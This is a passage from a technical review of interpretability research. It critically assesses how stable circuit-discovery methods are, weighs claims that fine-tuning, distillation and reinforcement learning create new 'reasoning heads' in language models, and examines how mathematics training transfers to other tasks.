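To attribute a changed circuit to fine-tuning, we need to know how much circuits differ when the model stays the same. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this with EAP-IG in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They made 100 new versions of each dataset by randomly drawing prompts from it with replacement, found a circuit for each version, and calculated the Jaccard overlap between the edges of every pair of circuits.

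| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Matching a verb to its subject | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Choosing a later year | Not reported | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The average overlap was 0.56. For two circuits of equal size with overlap $J$, the number of edges added or removed, as a share of the edges in the original circuit, is $2(1-J)/(1+J)$. An overlap of 0.56 therefore corresponds to an edge change of 56%, even though the model hasn't changed.

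This number doesn't apply directly to Pythia-1.4B, because the circuits in this analysis were much smaller, often a few dozen edges or fewer, and the tasks were different. If Wang and colleagues used the same held-out problems at every checkpoint, random sampling alone would not create changes between their circuits. But they might still have found different changes with another set of problems.

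The instability arises partly because an edge's importance varies from prompt to prompt. When Méloux and colleagues patched edges exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half the mean effect. With the faster EAP estimate, it was often larger than the mean. A small shift in the average score can then push an edge across the cutoff.

Circuits also vary with the settings of the method used to find them. Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits for the later-year task in GPT-2 small while changing the data, the scoring method and other settings. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. They report that 7 edges appeared in over 80% of the circuits, although their list of frequencies has only 4 above that level. Because the settings changed between runs, the variation reflects the choice of method as well as sampling.

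A better scoring method can reduce some of the noise. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that EAP-IG multiplies the average slope by the total change in an activation, even if most of that change happens where the slope is zero. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each slope by the change that occurs at that point:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,(a^{k+1}-a^k).$$

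Here $M$ is the task measure, $a$ is the activation, and $x^0,\dots,x^K$ are evenly spaced points between the corrupted and clean inputs. Suppose an activation rises by 1.8 in the first of two steps, where the slope is 0, and by 0.2 in the second, where the slope is 1. Its contribution is 0.2, which CEAP calculates correctly. EAP-IG multiplies the average slope of 0.5 by the total change of 2 and gets 1.0.

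For each task, Wu and colleagues found circuits from four different samples of 1,000 prompts. The circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much with CEAP as with EAP-IG.

### The same head can receive different signals

Some of the variation isn't noise, because a model can use different circuits for different wordings of the same task. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that asked GPT-2 small to match a verb to its subject. The sentence templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group but hardly at all between them.

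Wording sometimes matters less than this. Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts for their other two tasks. The effect seems to depend on the task, the model and the kind of rewording.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced what individual heads respond to. They searched for the smallest set of incoming signals that a head needs in order to attend to a particular word. They used prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", where the answer is "Mary".

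GPT-2 small used one kind of circuit when the answer was the first name in the sentence and another when it was the second. In Pythia-160M, the circuits depended more on the surface wording. In GPT-2 small, head 9 in layer 9 copies the right name to the output. It was part of both circuits but received very different signals in each. Several earlier heads marked the answer as the second item in a pair when it came second, while the signals seemed to describe more general features of the sentence structure when it came first.

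A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. But the difference between the signals doesn't depend on the descriptions. It is an example of the same node having different connections in a model whose weights are fixed.

They found that the multilingual model mGPT similarly used many of the same components for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts, but that some signals between those components were specific to one language. Wang and colleagues' pattern of stable components and changing connections is therefore not unique to fine-tuning.

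Circuits also look more stable when their units are larger, partly because a large unit can do many things. Li and Subramani compared circuits for different prompts of one task, again without training, and counted a component as common if it appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits. In a typical case, common components made up 88.6% of a circuit of heads and MLP blocks, but common neurons made up only 3.9% of a circuit of individual MLP neurons.

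### The same algorithm can use different heads

Heads can also change while the model's method stays the same. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed Pythia models through pretraining on 300 billion tokens in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 began to copy names to the output after about 4 billion tokens, then suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, a head in layer 5 stopped predicting the next item in sequences such as days of the week, just as a head in layer 11 became better at it.

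To test whether the model's method had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the finished model completes the sentences about names. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use that information to direct attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name or suppresses the wrong one. At each checkpoint, they identified the heads that had these roles and used path patching to measure how much each step contributed.

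The steps' contributions stayed fairly steady after the circuit formed, even when individual heads changed roles. Each step generally accounted for more than half of its possible effect, and the last step for more than 70%. This suggests that the algorithm survived, though some calculations within a step may have changed.

This result comes from pretraining rather than fine-tuning, and the tasks were simple ones that the models had already learned. Still, it means that a changed list of heads, like a changed list of edges, isn't enough to conclude that a model has found a new method.

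### The control that a before-and-after comparison needs

A comparison should first measure how much circuits differ within each model. Researchers can draw many datasets for the same task, find a circuit for each one in both the base and the fine-tuned model, and use one minus the Jaccard overlap as the distance between two circuits. The change due to training is then

$$D_{\text{between}}-\tfrac{1}{2}\,(D_{\text{base}}+D_{\text{tuned}}),$$

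where $D_{\text{between}}$ is the average distance between a circuit from one model and a circuit from the other, and $D_{\text{base}}$ and $D_{\text{tuned}}$ are the average distances within each model. With invented values of 0.60, 0.40 and 0.44, the edges differ by 0.60 in total, but only 0.18 of this is more than one would find without training. The prompts, the scoring method and the number of edges must be the same for both models. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers should call a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets is above 0.8.

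Wang and colleagues altered between 10% and 90% of the problems in a dataset and measured how many of the circuit's edges stayed the same. The circuits were much more stable in the base and fine-tuned models than in a model with random weights. They used this result to argue that the circuits were real, but didn't subtract the remaining variation from their change rates.

Even a change that exceeds this variation might have little to do with learning arithmetic. Training a second copy of the base model for as long on the same problems, but with shuffled answers, would show how much the edges change when there is no correct method to learn. Running each model's circuit in the other model would then test whether the edges that changed only after training on correct answers are the ones that produce those answers.

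## Training on reasoning traces and by reinforcement: do new heads appear?

Prakash and colleagues concluded that arithmetic training mostly improved a mechanism that Llama-7B already had. By contrast, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) report in *Thinking Sparks!* that training a model to reason at length produces new "reasoning heads", which contribute almost nothing in the base model but become essential after training.

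### How a head counts as emergent

Park and colleagues use EAP-IG to find one circuit in a baseline model and another in a version trained to reason. They call a head emergent if it is in the trained model's circuit but not in the baseline's. To build each circuit, they take the 5,000 highest-scoring edges and drop those below a threshold of 0.1.

A head can therefore be active in the baseline and still count as emergent after training. If its strongest edge scores 0.09 before training and 0.11 afterwards, the head appears only in the post-training circuit, even though it was already contributing about 80% as much before.

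Most of the results come from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model whose own circuit has 56 heads. The table shows how many heads emerged after each kind of training. The circuits come from the problems in AIME'24, the 2024 edition of a difficult American mathematics competition.

| Training | Data | Emergent heads |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Solutions written by the larger model DeepSeek-R1 | 32 |
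| SFT | OpenR1-Math-220k, a set of worked solutions | 34 |
| GRPO | OpenR1-Math-220k | 19 |
| GRPO | GSM8K, a set of school word problems | 20 |

Distillation here means SFT on a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek trained and released the distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Park and colleagues did the other three training runs themselves and built a new circuit every 100 steps. They also examined a 7B version of the distilled model, repeated SFT and GRPO on Llama-3.2-1B, and studied Qwen3-8B, which can switch its reasoning on or off.

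Park and colleagues may have compared the distilled models with the wrong baseline. Their appendix lists the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math as baselines, but *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists the plain versions as the models DeepSeek started from. If both are right, some of the 32 heads may reflect the baseline's instruction tuning rather than distillation.

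### Heads that stay and heads that come and go

After distillation, the circuit kept all of the baseline's MLP blocks and about two thirds of its 56 heads (roughly 37). It lost roughly 19 heads and gained roughly 32.

SFT produced a similar pattern. About half of the emergent heads appeared within the first 100 steps, and most of them were still in the circuit at the end of training. They were mainly in the middle and late layers, while the distilled model's new heads were mainly in the early and middle layers.

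Under GRPO, fewer heads emerged, and they kept entering and leaving the circuit. Park and colleagues report that the number of new heads rose and fell with the reward. They interpret this as a search in which training adds heads to the circuit, keeps the useful ones and drops the rest. They base this on how similar the head-count and reward curves look, and give no measure of how closely the curves match.

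Heads could also appear and disappear because their scores are close to the cutoff. Circuits can differ a good deal even without training, and Park and colleagues don't report how many heads would "emerge" between two circuits from the same model. SFT circuits were steadier under the same method, but SFT may have moved more heads' scores well past the cutoff.

SFT also used a learning rate 40 times that of the main GRPO run (0.00004 versus 0.000001), which could by itself make SFT change more heads. Park and colleagues also plot a GRPO run at 0.00002 but don't discuss how its pattern differs.

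The contrast was weaker in Llama-3.2-1B. SFT again added many lasting heads, but GRPO also activated many more heads after step 500 than it had in Qwen. Park and colleagues suggest that Llama started out weaker at mathematics and had to improve more broadly.

### Removing the emergent heads

To test whether the emergent heads matter, Park and colleagues set the outputs of about 5 to 10 of them to zero in the distilled models. For comparison, they did the same with heads found only in the baseline's circuit and with heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and AMC is an easier competition than AIME. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

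| Distilled model | Heads set to zero | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | Reasoning heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | Baseline heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B | TriviaQA heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | Reasoning heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | Baseline heads | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
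| 7B | TriviaQA heads | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Park and colleagues cite the 1.5B model's drop from 30.0 to 26.6 as evidence that the heads matter, but this is a difference of one problem. The model's drop on AIME'25 is three problems.

The AMC scores fit a set of 83 problems, the size that *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) gives for its version of the test. If so, the 1.5B model solved 6 fewer problems with the reasoning heads zeroed and 11 fewer with the baseline heads zeroed. Zeroing the baseline heads also lowered the GPQA score more. The reasoning heads seem to matter more only on the two AIME tests.

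In the 7B model, zeroing either the reasoning heads or the baseline heads raised the AIME'24 score by four problems, and zeroing the TriviaQA heads raised it by three. Park and colleagues suggest that some heads interfere with the model's reasoning. Chance is a simpler explanation, because three quite different interventions had almost the same effect.

Differences of this size are common between runs of the same model. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models, including these two distilled ones, with 20 random seeds each. The standard deviation across seeds was 5 to 15 points, and they recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small. Park and colleagues say they average over several responses, but every AIME and AMC score in the table matches a whole number of correct answers, as one would expect from a single response per problem.

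The type of ablation also matters. In a pilot on the 1.5B model, Park and colleagues mean-ablated five heads instead of zeroing them. The AMC score fell from about 60 to about 50 whether they ablated reasoning heads or baseline heads. They then chose zero ablation because mean ablation hardly separated the two groups. They had reason to doubt their averages, since the prompts vary so much in length and content. Still, the pilot is evidence against a special role for the reasoning heads, and zeroing heads can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to reasoning.

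### The same heads in the baseline model

If the emergent reasoning heads were inactive before training, zeroing them in the baseline model should have little effect. Park and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Zeroing the reasoning heads lowered its AIME'24 score from 13.3 to 9.0, and zeroing the baseline heads lowered it to 8.3. On AMC, the score fell from 38.5 to 35.6 and 34.2, respectively. These differences are small and noisy, but they don't suggest that the reasoning heads were less important than the baseline heads.

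They also intervened on heads that emerged during their own SFT and GRPO runs. In some tests they multiplied the heads' outputs by 1.3 or 0.5 instead of removing them:

| Change | AIME'24 | AMC | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 38.5 | 56.0 |
| SFT heads set to zero | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| SFT heads multiplied by 1.3 | 0.00 | 37.3 | 58.2 |
| GRPO heads halved | 3.33 | 42.1 | 63.0 |
| GRPO heads multiplied by 1.3 | 3.33 | 30.1 | 60.2 |

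In the second row, zeroing about ten SFT heads reduced every score almost to nothing. The published table lists the model as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and the first row has the baseline's scores. If the ablated model was the baseline, it already depended on these heads before any SFT, so they can't be new. The paper's text is less clear about which model was ablated, because it also reports the collapse at every checkpoint.

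The GRPO heads come from the circuit after 100 training steps on GSM8K. Halving them lowered the AIME'24 score from 13.3 to 3.3 but raised the MATH score from 56 to 63. Park and colleagues conclude that these heads help with AIME-style problems and hurt performance on others.

But strengthening the same heads had the same effect on AIME'24 and also improved MATH. The heads' normal strength may be best for AIME, so that any change hurts, but the drop is only from four problems to one. The MATH result is more reliable because that test has 500 problems, so a seven-point change is 35 problems. It shows that scaling these heads can affect performance, but not what they do or whether training gave them that role.

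More heads also didn't mean better reasoning. After SFT, the model newly failed more problems than it newly solved. In one example, it reached the correct answer of 540, then kept checking its work and finished with 286. GRPO on GSM8K did raise the AIME'24 score from 13.3 to about 20 and the MATH score from 56 to about 67 after 100 to 200 steps, but later checkpoints lost part of the gain.

### Different models, different texts

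The most serious problem is that the baseline and the trained model are given different text. For the baseline, the clean text is the start of one of its own answers, such as "To determine the molecular", and the corrupted text is the start of a reasoning model's answer. For the reasoning model, these are swapped, so the clean text starts with something like "Okay, so I have this problem".

A head that responds to the second kind of opening can therefore appear in the reasoning model's circuit but not in the baseline's, even if it works identically in both models. The circuits also mostly describe how a model continues its first few words, long before the calculations that solve the problem.

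Park and colleagues' own examples show that changing the text can change a circuit even when the weights stay the same. When they left out the marker that opens the distilled 7B model's reasoning, its circuit became more complex. Qwen3-8B also used many more heads with its reasoning switched off than with it on.

This could also explain part of the difference between SFT and GRPO. In the published examples, the model writes in a new conversational style after SFT ("Okay, let's try to figure out this problem") but keeps the baseline's textbook style after GRPO. If the clean prompts differed in the same way, more emergent heads would probably appear after SFT even if both methods had changed the heads equally.

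*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a few tokens at the start of an answer, such as line breaks followed by "Okay", are enough to make base models reason. If the baseline were given the reasoning model's opening, it might therefore use some of the same "emergent" heads. Finding each model's circuits on both models' answers would test this and separate the effect of training from the effect of the text.

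In Park and colleagues' circuits, the highest-scoring heads differ between the trained model run on its own text and the baseline run on its own text. In Qwen2.5-Math, more heads join the circuit after SFT and distillation than after GRPO, and they stay in it longer. But the experiments don't establish that these heads were unused before training, or that they cause the trained models' improvement in mathematics.

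### Stronger and more varied activity after RL

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, measured how all the connections between a model's attention blocks and MLP blocks changed after RL. They treated each block as a whole and didn't look for particular heads. They scored the connections with EAP, using zeros instead of activations from a corrupted prompt, and the loss on the model's own answer.

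They compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each, before and after further training. For each pair, they used only mathematics problems that both models solved with answers of similar length, and drew 100 of these for each setting. They cut the answers at between 3% and 50% of the average length. From the edge scores they calculated three numbers:

- Intensity is the average size of the scores, ignoring their sign.
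- Complexity is the entropy of the distribution of score sizes, which is higher when the scores are more evenly spread over the range.
- Kurtosis is high when a few edges have extreme scores.

These are the results on GSM8K, using the longest answers for which each pair has results:

| Model and training | Intensity (× 10⁻⁴) | Complexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GRPO | 5.76 → 6.52 | 0.137 → 0.323 | 402 → 249 |
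| Mistral, PPO | 3.01 → 3.60 | 0.169 → 0.266 | 316 → 218 |
| Distilled Qwen, GRPO | 6.71 → 7.72 | 0.160 → 0.264 | 766 → 560 |
| Qwen2.5, DPO | 4.94 → 4.90 | 0.114 → 0.128 | 781 → 673 |

GRPO was developed from PPO, an older RL algorithm. In the three pairs trained with PPO or GRPO, intensity rose by 13% to 20%, complexity rose and kurtosis fell. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL makes models use more of their internal pathways, and in more varied ways.

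There were exceptions, mostly with short excerpts. In Mistral, complexity fell and kurtosis rose on all three datasets with excerpts only 3% of the average length. In DeepSeek-Math, intensity on a set of college problems fell at every length except the longest, where it rose by 2%.

DPO did not consistently increase intensity. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to DPO learning from stored pairs of answers, whereas PPO and GRPO learn from answers the model has just generated, which expose it to a wider range of solutions. But the comparison includes only one DPO-trained model, which also started from a different model, so it can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the starting model.

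The name "activation intensity" is misleading because the score multiplies a block's output by the slope of the loss, so it can rise even when the outputs stay the same. Each model's scores also come from its own answer, so the comparison is again between different texts, though matching the answers by length and correctness reduces this problem. The other two measures overlap. A few extreme scores raise the kurtosis, and if the histogram's bins are equally wide, they also lower the entropy by squeezing most edges into a few bins.

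Zhang and colleagues tried to show that these changes cause the better performance. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K twice, sampling its answers at a temperature of 0.6 in one run and 1.0 in the other (a higher temperature makes the sampling more random). At 0.6, intensity and complexity peaked higher midway through training, and accuracy climbed to 51.2%. At 1.0, the internal changes were weaker and accuracy stalled at around 36.5%.

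This shows that the same change in training affected both the internal measures and accuracy. Noisier sampling could make training less effective in general, which would worsen both without one causing the other. A direct test of causation would have to alter the internal activity itself.

None of this shows that new heads appeared. The same edges exist before and after training, and the average can rise because the model relies more on connections that already mattered. Zhang and colleagues describe RL as activating "dormant" circuits that SFT had left underused.

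### An old head with a new effect

*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how RL can work through heads that already had a function. The study used Qwen3 models, which reason at length in one mode and answer directly in the other. In the direct mode, the prompt contains an empty reasoning block, as if the model had already finished thinking.

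Zhu and colleagues trained the models with GRPO in the direct mode only. The 8B model's accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 0.17 to 0.43. Its answers grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens and contained many more phrases such as "wait". The original model already scored 0.74 in its reasoning mode, so they suspected that training had brought back part of that mode.

To see what keeps the original model in the direct mode, Zhu and colleagues looked for heads that attend to the empty block. Most heads gave it almost no attention, and only five to seven heads in each model gave it 10% or more. When they stopped the top 5% of heads from attending to the block, the 8B model's average activations moved 78% of the way towards the reasoning mode. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads moved the activations 3% of the way.

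They then used cross-model activation patching on fixed texts, copying one head's output at a time from the RL-trained 8B model into the original. Copying head 19 in layer 18 (counting from 1) alone produced 44% of the shift towards the reasoning mode that RL had caused at a later layer. In the original model, this head was already among the top 0.2% of heads for attention to the empty block. The heads with the largest effects in the 4B and 1.7B models also read the block.

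This head already helped to control which mode the model was in before RL, and RL changed its output in a way that made the model reason more. A comparison of circuits could easily label such a head as new if RL changed its score enough. As with the box circuit, patching doesn't show whether RL changed the head's own weights or only its inputs.

The single-head test measured only activations, but a broader test by Zhu and colleagues connects the reasoning mode to accuracy. They found eight directions in each layer's activations that capture much of the difference between the two modes in the original 8B model. As the trained model wrote its answers, they reset its activations to the original model's values along these directions only. This lowered its accuracy from 0.411 to 0.244, removing 75% of the gain from RL. Copying the trained model's values along these directions into the original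 model gave it 50% of the gain. Repeating both tests with eight control directions, chosen because the original model's activations vary most along them, removed 22% of the gain and transferred 25%.

Qwen3 had already learned to reason before this RL began, so we can't tell from these results where its reasoning heads came from. Models without earlier reasoning training are a better test. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that the layers most important for mathematical reasoning are largely fixed after pretraining, though individual heads within those layers could still change.

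Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested how much of a reasoning model's advantage they could recreate in its base model. They sorted the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each type, they trained a vector that makes the base model write that type of sentence when added to its activations. The base model then wrote the answers. Where the two models would have chosen different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add.

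With four RL-trained models, this closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between base and reasoning model on average, while steering only 5–12% of the tokens. With four distilled models, it closed 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, and that distillation adds new ones.

The method doesn't depend on lists of heads, and it independently supports the idea that SFT changes a model more than RL does. The evidence about RL is stronger than the evidence about distillation, because the base model did most of the reasoning with its weights unchanged, though with frequent guidance from the trained model. The low figure for distillation is harder to interpret. It could mean that distillation built new mechanisms, or that it changed how the model uses old ones in ways that a single added vector can't reproduce. Recovery was close to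 zero for the two smallest distilled models but 15–20% for the 14B and 32B ones, so it depends on the base model as well as the type of training.

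## When training on one task helps or harms another

Training a model on mathematics usually improves its mathematical ability, but the effect on its other abilities is harder to predict. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured that effect in more than 20 open models fine-tuned for reasoning.

### Transfer from mathematics in existing models

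They compared each model with the one it started from on three groups of benchmarks:

- The mathematics group contains AIME'24, AIME'25, MATH500 and OlympiadBench.
- The other reasoning tasks are science questions (GPQA), programming (LiveCodeBench), planning (ACPBench) and medical exams (HeadQA).
- The non-reasoning tasks are questions about a passage (CoQA), common sense about time (MC-TACO), following instructions (IFEval) and recognising invented facts (HaluEval).

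Their transferability index compares a model's gains in one group with its gains in mathematics:

$$\mathrm{TI}_g=100\times\frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}},\qquad \Delta R_g=\text{the average over group } g \text{ of } \frac{\text{new score}-\text{old score}}{\text{old score}}.$$

If a model's mathematics scores doubled and its planning and science scores rose by half, its index for the other reasoning tasks would be 50. A negative index means the model got worse at that group of tasks.

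The paper's main table gives the index for nine SFT models and six RL models. For non-reasoning tasks, the index is negative for all the SFT models, from −3.1 to −166.3, and positive for five of the RL models. For other reasoning tasks, it is positive for eight of the SFT models and all the RL models.

However, seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned models, and all six RL models started from pretrained ones. An instruction-tuned model's score can fall further on a test such as IFEval because it starts higher. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, scores 80.0% with instruction tuning and 47.4% without it. The one RL model with a negative index, DAPO-Qwen-32B, fits this explanation. Its starting model already scored 83.8% on IFEval, and RL lowered that to 59.8%.

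The index can also make tiny changes look large. A 1.5-billion-parameter RL model has an index of 104.5 for non-reasoning tasks, even though its average score on them fell slightly. The index is high because the model's CoQA score rose from 0.3% to 1.3%, which counts as a gain of 333%.

### The same mathematics problems, with SFT and with RL

In a controlled experiment, Huan and colleagues avoided the problem of different starting models by training the same model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on 47,000 mathematics problems in three ways. In two SFT runs, the model learned to reproduce correct solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B, with long reasoning in one run and without it in the other. In the RL run, the model wrote its own solutions, and GRPO rewarded correct final answers.

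The table shows average accuracy in each group, calculated from the individual benchmark scores. (Huan and colleagues print 60.0 for the RL model's other reasoning tasks, but its four scores average 51.0.)

| Benchmark group | Base model | SFT with long reasoning | SFT without long reasoning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
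| Non-reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

Nearly all of the large apparent gain in other reasoning from both SFT runs comes from ACPBench, where the base model scored 10.7% and every trained model scored at least 65%. The questions are multiple-choice, and 10.7% is worse than guessing among nine options, so the base model probably often failed to give an answer in the expected form. Without ACPBench, SFT with long reasoning raised the average only from 36.6% to 37.5%, while RL raised it to 46.2%.

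*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) similarly concludes that much of base models' improvement from reasoning training comes from better instruction following. We can infer little from such gains about whether mathematics and planning share a mechanism.

Some of the drop in non-reasoning scores after SFT may also come from a change in the form of the model's responses. After SFT with long reasoning, HaluEval fell from 35.7% to 2.3% and IFEval from 69.2% to 42.3%. The released Qwen3-14B model's scores differ even more between its direct and reasoning modes. It scores 70.7% on HaluEval and 90.5% on IFEval with reasoning off, but 5.5% and 42.9% with reasoning on. Both modes use the same weights, so a model can score much lower on these tests without having lost the ability to do the tasks.

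One published answer shows how training on long reasoning can harm performance on another task. Asked to write a resignation email, the model debated the instructions, repeated itself for 3,120 tokens and never wrote the email. But supervised fine-tuning without long reasoning also lowered scores to 3.3% on HaluEval and 41.4% on IFEval, so long reasoning can't explain all the losses.

The SFT runs also used a learning rate 50 times that of the RL run, so the comparison doesn't isolate the training objective. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) argues that SFT's apparent failure to generalise can come from training too briefly, and that the quality of the solutions and the base model's ability also matter.

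### RL can cause losses too

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B on mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' collection. RL made both models better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model got better and the other got worse. SFT lowered Gemma's scores on everything outside mathematics but improved Qwen's on some knowledge and planning tasks.

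The example solutions for SFT came from a larger Qwen model, which may be why they suited Qwen better. RL still looks safer than SFT in these experiments. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) finds that RL on mathematics harms other skills less than SFT does, but brings only limited gains outside mathematics.

### Changes in representations and word choice

Huan and colleagues also measured how far training moved the models' internal activations. They reduced each layer's activations to two numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. They then averaged these numbers over the layers and calculated the distance between the averages before and after training.

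| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with long reasoning | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| SFT without long reasoning | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |
| RL | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |

They conclude that RL performs better on other tasks because it preserves the base model's representations. The last column doesn't support this well, because the size of the shift in activations doesn't predict whether training helps or harms. RL and SFT with long reasoning moved the activations almost equally far on non-reasoning tasks, yet accuracy rose by 8 points after RL and fell by 25 after SFT. SFT without long reasoning moved them three times as far, but accuracy fell by only 17 points.

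The models' word choices changed less after RL than after SFT. Huan and colleagues checked where each token written by a trained model ranked among the base model's likely next tokens. The average shift was 0.98 places for RL and 10.6 for SFT without long reasoning. In a short algebra puzzle, 15 of the RL model's tokens had changed rank, including "define" and "add". The SFT model trained on long reasoning had 390 such tokens, many of them words like "Wait" and "Alternatively".

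The SFT model has a higher count partly because it wrote a much longer answer, but length doesn't explain the difference in averages. RL trains a model on its own answers, so its wording should change less.

### Are the layers that change most the ones that matter?

These measurements cover whole layers and outputs. To find out whether shared components explain transfer, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, compared circuits for different tasks. They fully fine-tuned GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B on six datasets:

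| Type of task | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Classifying the sentiment of reviews | Yelp, SST-2 |
| Answering questions about a passage | SQuAD, CoQA |
| Translating English into French | KDE4, Tatoeba |

For each task, they scored edges with EAP and kept the top 400, which preserved at least 90% of the model's performance. Patching those edges with corrupted activations lowered performance by 79% to 86%. But patching 400 random edges also lowered it by 44% to 67%, which means that much of the drop isn't specific to the selected edges.

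Li and colleagues then compared each layer's importance with how much its attention patterns had changed. The important edges were concentrated in a few layers, while the attention changes were spread more evenly. The layers whose attention changed most generally did not contain the most important edges, so the size of a change does not reliably indicate where an improvement came from.

### Does component overlap predict transfer?

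Next, Li and colleagues trained each model on one dataset and tested it on the four datasets from the other two types of task, which gave 24 training and test pairs per model. Performance on the second task generally fell. They report that in all four models, it fell more when the two tasks shared more of their top 400 edges, with a correlation of 0.5 in GPT-2 small.

The losses and overlaps listed in the paper's appendix don't reproduce this result. If the changes listed without a plus or minus sign are all losses, the correlations between overlap and loss are about 0.55 for Qwen2-0.5B, 0.26 for Llama-3.2-1B, −0.06 for GPT-2 small and −0.28 for Llama-2-7B. With 24 pairs, a correlation between about −0.4 and 0.4 could easily be due to chance, so only Qwen2-0.5B shows a clear relationship. In Llama-2-7B, the four pairs with the most overlap lost less than 5% each, and the pair with the least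 overlap lost 88%.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the training task predicts the loss much better than overlap does. The loss was between 53% and 99% in all eight pairs where the model was trained on sentiment, and less than 30% in all 16 other pairs, although the overlaps were similar in the two groups. This is probably because sentiment training teaches the model to answer with a single label, which doesn't help it translate a sentence.

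The appendix also covers pairs of similar tasks, such as training on Yelp and testing on SST-2. Across the four models, performance on the second dataset rose in 23 of 24 cases. The exception was Qwen2-0.5B, whose score on KDE4 fell 10% after training on Tatoeba. The following cases show that the amount of overlap is a poor predictor of whether training on one task helps or harms another. Changes are relative to the score before training.

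| Model | Trained on → tested on | Shared edges | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Yelp → SST-2 | 45% | +47% |
| GPT-2 small | SST-2 → KDE4 | 42% | −71% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | CoQA → SQuAD | 40% | +57% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Tatoeba → SST-2 | 42% | −61% |
| Llama-2-7B | SST-2 → Yelp | 8% | +89% |
| Llama-2-7B | SQuAD → Tatoeba | 4% | −88% |

The overlap also seems to depend on the training it is supposed to predict. In GPT-2 small, the overlap is 45% when the model trains on Yelp and is tested on SST-2, but 37% in the other direction. If the circuits were the same two sets of 400 edges in both cases, the overlap would be the same, so at least one circuit must come from a model that has already been fine-tuned. A useful predictor would have to compare circuits in the base model, before fine-tuning.

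Even then, the amount of overlap would be hard to interpret. In the Gemma-2 models that Li and Subramani tested, EAP-IG selected identical sets of heads and MLP blocks for Boolean logic and for completing a sentence with the right name. Yet variants of the same task can have quite different circuits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds an average Jaccard overlap of 0.30 to 0.66 between the top edges of such variants' circuits. The most similar pair of datasets in Li and colleagues' experiments would have a Jaccard overlap of only 0.34.

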